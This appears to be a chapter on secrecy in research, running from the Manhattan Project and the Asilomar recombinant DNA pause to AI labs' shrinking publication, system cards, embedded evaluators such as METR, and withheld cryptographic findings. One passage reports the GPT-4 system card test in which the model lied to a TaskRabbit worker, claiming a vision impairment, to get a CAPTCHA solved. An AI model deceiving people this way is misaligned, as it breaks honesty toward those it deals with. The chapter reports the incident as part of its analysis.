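General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the American atomic bomb, limited each worker's knowledge to what the job required. This compartmentalisation kept the work secret, and Groves also valued it because it made people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon. Elected politicians knew little more. According to Shapin, the project's leaders worried that if too many officials heard of it, someone might decide it was a waste of money and cut its funding.

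The scientists who designed the atomic bomb worked at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under J. Robert Oppenheimer. At first he was keen to make it a military laboratory, and he even took the army's physical examination. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) describes how other physicists talked him out of it. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher threatened not to join, and when Bacher did accept a post, his letter included his resignation, effective the day the laboratory became military. The laboratory stayed civilian. Physicists of that calibre were scarce, and they had the most power over the terms before they signed up.

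In May 1943 Hans Bethe proposed a weekly colloquium where the whole staff could hear about each other's work. Oppenheimer used the first one to review the entire programme, which disturbed Groves. They compromised by admitting only people with a science degree whose colleagues had vouched for them, which shut out most of the technicians. Speakers were also to limit what they said about the project's other sites. Ben Diven, who worked at Los Alamos, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that Oppenheimer insisted "everything could be discussed there", but records from the time show that discussion was more restricted. The laboratory was allowed its internal freedom because no information could leave without Groves's approval, though it could come in from the rest of the project.

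Secrecy was only one reason people at Los Alamos knew little about the rest of the project. Early plans were for 30 to 70 scientists, but by June 1945 about 8,750 people lived there. As early as November 1943, Oppenheimer was warning his board that the divisions were losing touch with one another. Specialisation would have had that effect even without security rules, and it will have the same effect in an AI lab that grows quickly.

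### Objecting from inside the project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Germany. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes an essay in which he says he never imagined using the bomb, even against the Germans. Over dinner in March 1944, he heard Groves say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had given up on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

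The head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of spying. *Rotblat Account* says that Rotblat could easily show it contained fabrications, and that the intelligence chief conceded it was worthless. The chief still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. Hirschman thought that people who quit a dangerous organisation should denounce it from outside, but the terms of Rotblat's departure prevented him from doing so at the time.

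Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined the bomb project because of the danger from Germany, but they stayed after that danger had gone, and the project went on much as before. Rotblat gives their reasons as curiosity about whether the bomb would work, the hope of saving American lives in the war with Japan, and fear for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide. He was writing forty years later and had not been free to question them at the time, but *The early days of Pugwash*, in Physics Today, also attributes their staying largely to inertia.

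The next objection came from the project's Chicago laboratory in June 1945. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb to other nations on a desert or barren island, because they thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to prevent an arms race. Four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, advised the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The forecast about secrecy was roughly right, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, although spies had helped the Soviet program.

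Army censors cut passages from the Franck Report before its publication in 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that several of the cuts had no technical justification. Rules meant to protect dangerous knowledge were also used to protect the Manhattan Project from embarrassment. One censored sentence, which Wellerstein had to decipher under heavy ink, appears to warn that unannounced use of the atomic bomb might make other nations see America as "a nascent Germany".

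Szilard, who had helped write the report, then organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had first published the surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) had 69 co-signers. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the military stopped people circulating it at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, saying that it revealed the bomb's existence, and Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it at Los Alamos. Compartmentalisation also limited support, since few workers knew enough to have an opinion. Groves kept the petition until August, an official filed it as "Secret", and Truman never saw it.

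Groves was meanwhile looking for grounds to prosecute Szilard. On 4 July 1945 he wrote to Lindemann, to whom Szilard had proposed a secrecy pact ten years before, asking whether Szilard had ever told him anything secret. *Groves Seeks Evidence* reproduces the letter. Most of the petition's signers did not continue in weapons research after the war, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they no longer wanted to.

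### The biologists' pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned an experiment that could have put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Another biologist telephoned to object, and Berg shelved the plan. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a fairly easy way to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Many laboratories wanted to use the technique, known as recombinant DNA.

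In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*. They asked biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without new rules. Most of the others preferred to match precautions to the estimated risk. Sydney Brenner argued for using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do no harm. Lawyers warned that researchers could be sued if someone fell ill, which reportedly focused the scientists'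 attention. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and a ban on the most worrying experiments.

The NIH began to relax the rules within a few years. This may resemble the drift Vaughan found at NASA, since biologists had noticed that nothing had gone wrong, but they had also tested what they feared and were learning why the danger was smaller than they had thought. In one experiment, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which stayed uninfected.

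The biologists could pause in public because the danger they feared came from doing the experiments. Reading about them was harmless, and explaining the risk made other people more careful. With fission, the knowledge itself was dangerous, and a physicist who explained the silence would have pointed Germany towards the bomb. The physicists also believed they were in a race with Hitler, so a pause in the research could have been fatal, whereas a biologist who waited seven months lost at most some credit.

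Government funding also mattered, because most American molecular biologists depended on grants and the NIH could enforce its rules by withholding them. There was not yet much industry to resist the rules. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer method in late 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, when the guidelines were almost finished. The NIH could not compel private companies to follow the guidelines. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in publicly funded institutions should act early, because once company scientists dominate a field it is too late.

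The Asilomar conference succeeded partly because it kept to a narrow question. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, although the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret weapons programme that would use the new methods. Laboratory containment could not protect against a government that wanted to make dangerous organisms.

### How well the comparisons fit AI labs

Altman told the *New York Times* in 2019 that OpenAI aspired to the scale of the Manhattan Project. Some Anthropic staff likened themselves to Oppenheimer when a reporter from the paper visited in 2023, and Calvin French-Owen, a former engineer at OpenAI, has compared it with Los Alamos. Grace interviewed Wellerstein for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, which wanted to know whether Szilard's early efforts had done any good. In 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar itself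 to agree on principles for their field. Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun endorsed the principles, which included a promise to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

The nuclear comparison fits AI labs in some ways. They also have rivals they distrust and research that others could build on, and they can reasonably fear that a pause would only give someone else the lead. Joliot published out of a mix of principle, rivalry and the need for funds, and an AI lab could plausibly have the same reasons.

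A large difference is that AI labs are privately owned. The physicists gave something up by not publishing, which is why Szilard wanted to pay the young ones for it, and that makes their fear easier to believe. A company that withholds a method because it is dangerous also keeps it from competitors, so secrecy at an AI lab is weaker evidence of fear than secrecy at Columbia was in 1940.

Unlike Rotblat, AI researchers can also leave for a rival and take what they know with them. This gives them some of the bargaining power that Rabi and Bacher had. It also gives their employers a commercial reason to compartmentalise, which Groves did not need.

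Containment is harder for the labs than it was in either earlier case. They sell their models to the public, and some dangers appear only when very many people use a system in ways its makers did not foresee. The biologists could keep a risky bacterium in a sealed room and still get the results they wanted, but a lab that sealed off its model could not sell it. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that secrecy has rarely stopped a country from getting nuclear weapons, and that cost, treaties and politics have mattered more. The need for advanced chips may limit the spread of AI in a similar way, since they are expensive and hard to hide in large numbers. But someone who steals a bomb design still needs the uranium, whereas a stolen model is a finished product that takes far fewer chips to run than to train.

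AI's closest equivalent to the 1974 letter came in March 2023, when thousands of people signed a call for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Berg, Cohen and Boyer were themselves able to do the experiments they asked others to put off. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter, and none of their companies paused.

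## Why do the labs publish less, and what do they disclose instead?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not explain how it had built the model. In 2015, it had encouraged its researchers to publish their papers and code. OpenAI's founders had expected this change since the month after they launched the lab, though it surprised many outsiders.

### Early warnings and GPT-2

On 2 January 2016, Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about a blog post that questioned whether AI research should be open. The post discussed a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Sutskever thought that if this happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, a lab that published everything would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough computing power. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less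 open" as AI gets closer.

VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quotes the rest of his reasoning, to which Musk answered "Yup." He wrote that the "Open" in the lab's name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing everything for now because it helped with recruitment.

OpenAI published the email in 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it chose a message that suited its case. But the email dates from January 2016, when OpenAI had no product and little to protect from competitors, which makes the fear of misuse easier to believe. The remark about recruitment is less flattering, because OpenAI had presented openness as a principle in its launch announcement three weeks earlier.

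OpenAI made a similar forecast publicly in its 2018 Charter. It said it was publishing most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It also worried about a late race to AGI and promised to stay at the cutting edge, but it did not give competition as a reason to publish less. People who joined after that had been warned that the lab would become more closed, and had reason to think that safety and security concerns would be the cause.

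OpenAI first acted on this in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It quoted the Charter's sentence and called the decision an experiment. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Publishing a model in steps, starting with smaller or more restricted versions and watching for harm along the way, is called staged release.

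By November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's writing was, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for a version half its size. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

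Many AI researchers thought from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some called the announcement a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, objected that AI had progressed largely through open sharing. In August 2019, two recent master's graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the withheld model, made with roughly $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that others could reproduce the work, and said it wanted to give people time to discuss the risks.

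It's hard to say who was right, because an absence of known misuse could mean that the fear was exaggerated, that the delay helped, or that nobody noticed the misuse.

### GPT-4 and the competitive reason

In 2020 OpenAI published the size of its next model, GPT-3, and described its training data, but offered the model only through an online service that it planned to charge for. OpenAI said the service would help pay for research and let the company cut off people who misused the model.

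With GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the methods as well. The technical report runs to nearly 100 pages but leaves out the model's size, the computing power, the training data and the training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The next day, Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, though he expected that to change. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years, because it made no sense to give away something as powerful as AGI would be.

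What a lab withholds is a clue to its motive. OpenAI explained how it made GPT-2 but withheld the finished model, which people might misuse. It sold access to GPT-4 but withheld the method, which mainly helps other AI developers. Withholding the method fits commercial rivalry better than fear of misuse. It could also fit the fear in Sutskever's 2016 email that someone reckless would build a dangerous system. In that case, the secrecy protects the public only if OpenAI is more careful than the developers it shuts out.

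Fears about safety can lead a research group to publish less even when it has no commercial reason to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit with nothing to sell, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default. By 2023 OpenAI had both motives, and its chief scientist said competition was the more important one.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and most other language models, and published it in 2017. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that they would now share papers only after the work had gone into products, the Washington Post reported that May. The timing suggests that a competitor's success prompted the change, since nothing comparable had happened that winter to make the research itself look more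 dangerous.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which had absorbed Google's other main AI research group, had further tightened its publication rules. Seven current and former research scientists there told Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris about tougher vetting, in which a researcher might have to persuade several colleagues to let a paper be published, and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The lab was most likely to hold back papers that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others. One scientist could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer paper now. A former researcher called being unable to publish a career killer, much as Merton's account of scientific credit would predict.

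DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that it was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish. The reply confirms that the policy was changing, but not how. Seven people are a small sample of a large lab, and scientists whose papers have been stuck in review may be more eager than others to talk to a reporter.

If the account is right, the embargo looks commercial. Six months is a long time in a market where companies replace their best models several times a year. The delay offers much less protection against a dangerous technique, which will probably be just as dangerous when the embargo ends. And a rule against papers that make Gemini look bad protects Google's reputation by withholding information from people who want to know how safe its models are. Former OpenAI staff have complained of similar obstacles to publishing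 on policy and economics.

### What the counts show

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence of a general fall in publishing between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025, and splits the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. It suggests two reasons for DeepMind's fall: deliberate withholding, for which it cites the Financial Times, and the lab's new responsibility for the Gemini product. Researchers who spend the year on a product have less to publish, even if the lab doesn't restrict publication.

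Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less, and they have no chatbots to protect, so part of the fall may come from how the main database collects papers, or from something affecting the whole field. The database holds no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues took those from the company's website. They did not do the same for Meta, whose output they probably undercount, and they noticed that one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations was missing. OpenAI and Anthropic each have just over 60 papers for the whole period, against 969 for Google and DeepMind together, so a few papers more or less could reverse the trend for either lab.

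*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) used a language model to review 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. The conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so the number of industry papers may not have fallen.

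Coakley and colleagues also checked each experimental paper for seven things another team would need to repeat the work, such as code, data and a description of the hardware. From 2018 onwards, papers with industry authors included these more often than purely academic ones, although the difference over the whole decade could have been due to chance. They suspect that the industry papers still appearing are essentially academic work, written by people with academic habits, and that companies share the code because it no longer gives them a competitive advantage. If so, a well-documented paper from a lab is weak evidence of how open the lab is with its most valuable work.

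A general decline in scientific openness is unlikely to explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind became more secretive. In the same data, the share of all experimental papers with both code and public data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024.

Companies also seem to have begun retreating from the conferences before ChatGPT. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers at ten conferences for company funding. The share that declared it rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in their data. These figures are minimums because authors don't always name their funders. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the race it set off can't explain the decline. Gnewuch and Ruas raise the possibility that big companies increasingly publish through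 their own channels and no longer need a conference to get attention.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their main model. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have run it since 2023. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in May 2024, and fell to about 40 in December 2025. In that latest edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Some of the 18-point drop comes from a harder test, because the researchers changed their questions and asked for more information in 2025. They also don't score the same companies every time.

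The index is the most relevant of these measures because it covers the details that OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. A drop in paper counts could mean that a lab is hiding its best ideas or only that it has stopped going to conferences.

### What the labs publish instead

OpenAI's prediction about safety research has been fairly accurate. Strauss and colleagues found that 16% of the companies' generative AI papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each received far more citations for such papers than any of the six universities.

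But the labs mostly study a model before its release, by testing it and training it to behave as intended. They write much less about what happens once people use it. When credit for joint papers is divided, companies account for nine papers on medical uses and eight on misinformation in the data, while universities account for 53 on each. Strauss and colleagues blame this partly on commercial incentives, since a company that documents harm from its own product may be helping someone sue it. They also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which draws attention to what a model might one day do on its own. On their account, belief in high stakes has affected which safety research the labs do as well as how much they share.

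System cards have partly replaced technical papers. They grew out of a 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues that developers publish a short "model card" stating what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. The labs' versions are now often much longer. OpenAI would not say how large the model was, but the GPT-4 system card describes a test in which GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

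A system card can therefore contain things that an ordinary research paper would never include, some of them embarrassing. Outsiders usually can't repeat the work from it, so most of it would fail LeCun's test for science. The lab chooses the tests, runs many of them itself, and decides when to publish. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, when many people were already using the model.

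Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its current models is acceptably low. Its August 2026 report has a public version and a fuller private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, though one that still fell short of doubling the pace. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true overall figure was above two.

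The public sentence was a fair summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two and how unsure the company was. This became known because Anthropic had shown the private version to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

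METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

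### Evaluators inside the labs

METR could make this comparison because it had become an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a lab's internal systems and staff as an employee. Anthropic announced the arrangement in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

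Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside evaluation as a substitute for publishing. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but says it can't release everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their reasoned conclusions. It thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, though both have less access and narrower publishing rights than METR.

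According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. In the first big assessment, published on 5 November, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over eleven weeks, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

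METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. The main published measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, which showed progress 1.9 times as fast. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

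Readers can't settle this for themselves, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to the notice that opens METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, to say that Anthropic had removed material, and to say whether the findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

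Anthropic's reason is believable, but it's weak evidence of the company's motive. A company that fears a reckless race has grounds to hide whatever would speed up its competitors, and so does a company that just wants to stay ahead of them. The material may well be as valuable as Anthropic suggests, if it shows how to speed up AI research.

METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions matter more, because they keep the evidence from other experts when a second reading would be most useful. Irene Solaiman led OpenAI's study of the GPT-2 release and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Commenting on the METR arrangement, she said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according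 to EconoTimes.

OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026 with agreements covering four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that each will work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Using four organisations makes it less likely that one group's blind spots decide the result, but OpenAI still has a say in which questions the assessors ask, because it has to agree to the scope.

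Embedded evaluators know far more than the referee of a conference paper, who sees only what is submitted and could not have caught the difference between Anthropic's two risk reports. But the labs choose their embedded evaluators, while anyone can read a published paper, including critics whom the lab would never have invited. Embedded evaluators may also know more about the company than some of its own staff, since the labs have tightened limits on what employees can see.

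### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

The labs' safety and commercial reasons for withholding information are usually hard to separate. Some recent discoveries in cryptography are an exception, because the main danger of publishing them is misuse.

In July 2026 Anthropic used one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to find two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms, and published both. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that one attack greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and the other works on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

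Because Anthropic published its results, other people could check them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack on HAWK is very easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code to see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to verify because it only makes an attack somewhat faster. A computer can check a formal proof of such a claim, but human experts often still have to check that the proof establishes the right statement.

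The labs treated their next findings very differently. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government, consulted it on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

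There is a strong case for saying so little. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software update can't fix them and the algorithms have to be replaced. That takes a long time even for two rich companies with advance notice, and a detailed paper would help attackers exploit the weaknesses before slower organizations could finish. There is also little sign of a commercial motive, since neither company sells attacks on encryption and each gave up the credit for a major result. Two fierce competitors managed the joint silence that Szilard could not arrange in 1939, though their task was easier because there were only two of them and a government was already involved.

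One weakness in the case for withholding a discovery is that others may make it too. The labs themselves noted that American companies are not the only ones doing this research. Two teams had found weaknesses independently, within months of each other, so a third may well do the same. Announcing that there is something to find also makes the search more attractive, just as the disappearance of well-known names from physics journals tipped off Soviet scientists.

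The silence left the public confused within days. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA alone called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Anthropic had also just published separate work on possible weaknesses in post-quantum methods, which added to the confusion. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with rumours, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed.

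Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, had published a response the day before the labs' announcement, titled *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to assess it and respond, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography is strong because experts have spent decades attacking it in the open and reviewing each other's work, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though the argument is common among cryptographers.

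The labs cited her in their announcement, and she agrees that the research should continue, but her argument counts against them if the secrecy lasts. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and reported what they found. If the most capable attackers are unreleased models at two companies that keep the results to themselves, other cryptographers will no longer know which methods have withstood attack. The announcement gave no date for publishing the details.

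The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US government, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Any cryptographer could test the attack on HAWK, but the banks and hospitals that may depend on the affected algorithms have to take the December findings on trust, without knowing which systems to replace first.

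## How did secrecy spread inside the labs?

The labs now also tell their own staff less than they used to. In early 2020, OpenAI announced its most secret project at an all-company meeting and kept out the interns, as Hao reported in her profile. By 2024, an OpenAI researcher needed clearance to talk about one of the company's new models in a shared office.

### Tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, described a practice at the company called "information tenting". Employees could learn about a project only after the company had "read them in", a phrase from intelligence work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) explains that tenting walled off code, data and even conversations between teams. OpenAI used it for o1, a model codenamed Strawberry and trained to reason through problems step by step.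 According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only people cleared for o1 could discuss it in communal spaces. One person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later began clearing people for only the parts they needed.

OpenAI installed fingerprint scanners in some areas, tightened entry to its data centres and vetted staff more closely. It kept its most sensitive technology on computers with no internet connection. Other internal systems could go online only with explicit approval, a policy called "deny by default". Its new head of information security, Dane Stuckey, came from Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the NSA, joined the board.

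The reported trigger was a strong and apparently cheap model that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released in January 2025, but the release probably sped up a change that had already begun. McKay puts the first changes in the summer of 2024, and OpenAI said it was investing in security generally and not responding to a particular incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Tenting also does little to stop distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers and is what OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. A customer can collect ChatGPT's answers without knowing how it works.

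Espionage explains tenting better. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from an employee forum. Tenting would have left less on that forum to steal. The US Justice Department had also charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies.

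A lab could fear spies out of concern for the public or for its profits. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes the company's measures as protecting shareholder value as much as state secrets. OpenAI was then worth nearly $300 billion.

### Secrecy at other labs

Anthropic was compartmentalising its research before DeepSeek's model came out. In August 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic limited how many people knew about each of its best training methods. He said that if everyone in a thousand-person company knew every secret, the company was certain to have a leaker and a spy. Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly* describes a more open company, where Amodei spends nearly 40% of his time on culture. Both could be accurate, because a company can debate its strategy with all its staff while telling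 few of them how it trains its models.

Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, had no product but was even more guarded. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that it discouraged employees from naming it on LinkedIn. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before an interview. Sutskever had favoured telling outsiders less since 2016, so fear of misuse is a plausible motive. Commercial interest is another, since the company's ideas were most of what its investors had paid for.

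DeepSeek reportedly made employees surrender their passports, so labs with different beliefs about the danger have adopted similar habits. DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts this, but the labs may also just be responding to the same threat of theft.

### Security levels in safety frameworks

Safety frameworks give labs a reason to restrict access even if they had no competitors. A thief who copies a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, can run it without the lab's safeguards, which is more dangerous if the model could help someone build a weapon. The frameworks therefore call for stronger security as models become more capable. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed five security levels, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Google DeepMind's framework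 has used these levels to recommend how much security particular capabilities need.

Anthropic first applied its own ASL-3 standard to a model in May 2025. The standard was meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and some employees, but only against the less targeted kinds of attack by governments. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the rule on employees and argues that the company probably does not meet the standard. Anthropic promised to guard against "basic" insiders, who had no access to the systems that process the model's weights. The standard excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who had such access or could request it temporarily. The obvious way to make the standard cover more employees is to give fewer of them access.

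Restricting the weights hinders safety work much less than tenting does, because a safety researcher can test a model through an internal service without being able to copy it. Tenting can also hide the code, data and plans that would help the researcher understand why the model misbehaves.

### How a safety team can lose sight of a project

Anyone who knows about a project could leak it, but they could also notice a flaw in it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the project and a 1% chance of spotting a particular flaw.

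| People with access | Chance of at least one leak | Chance that someone spots the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |

With these invented numbers, cutting the group from 1,000 people to 200 prevents most leaks and barely raises the chance that everyone misses the flaw, but cutting it to 50 makes it more likely than not that everyone misses it. In reality, some people are much better at finding flaws than others, so adding one good safety researcher to a project may greatly improve the chance of finding a flaw while hardly raising the risk of a leak.

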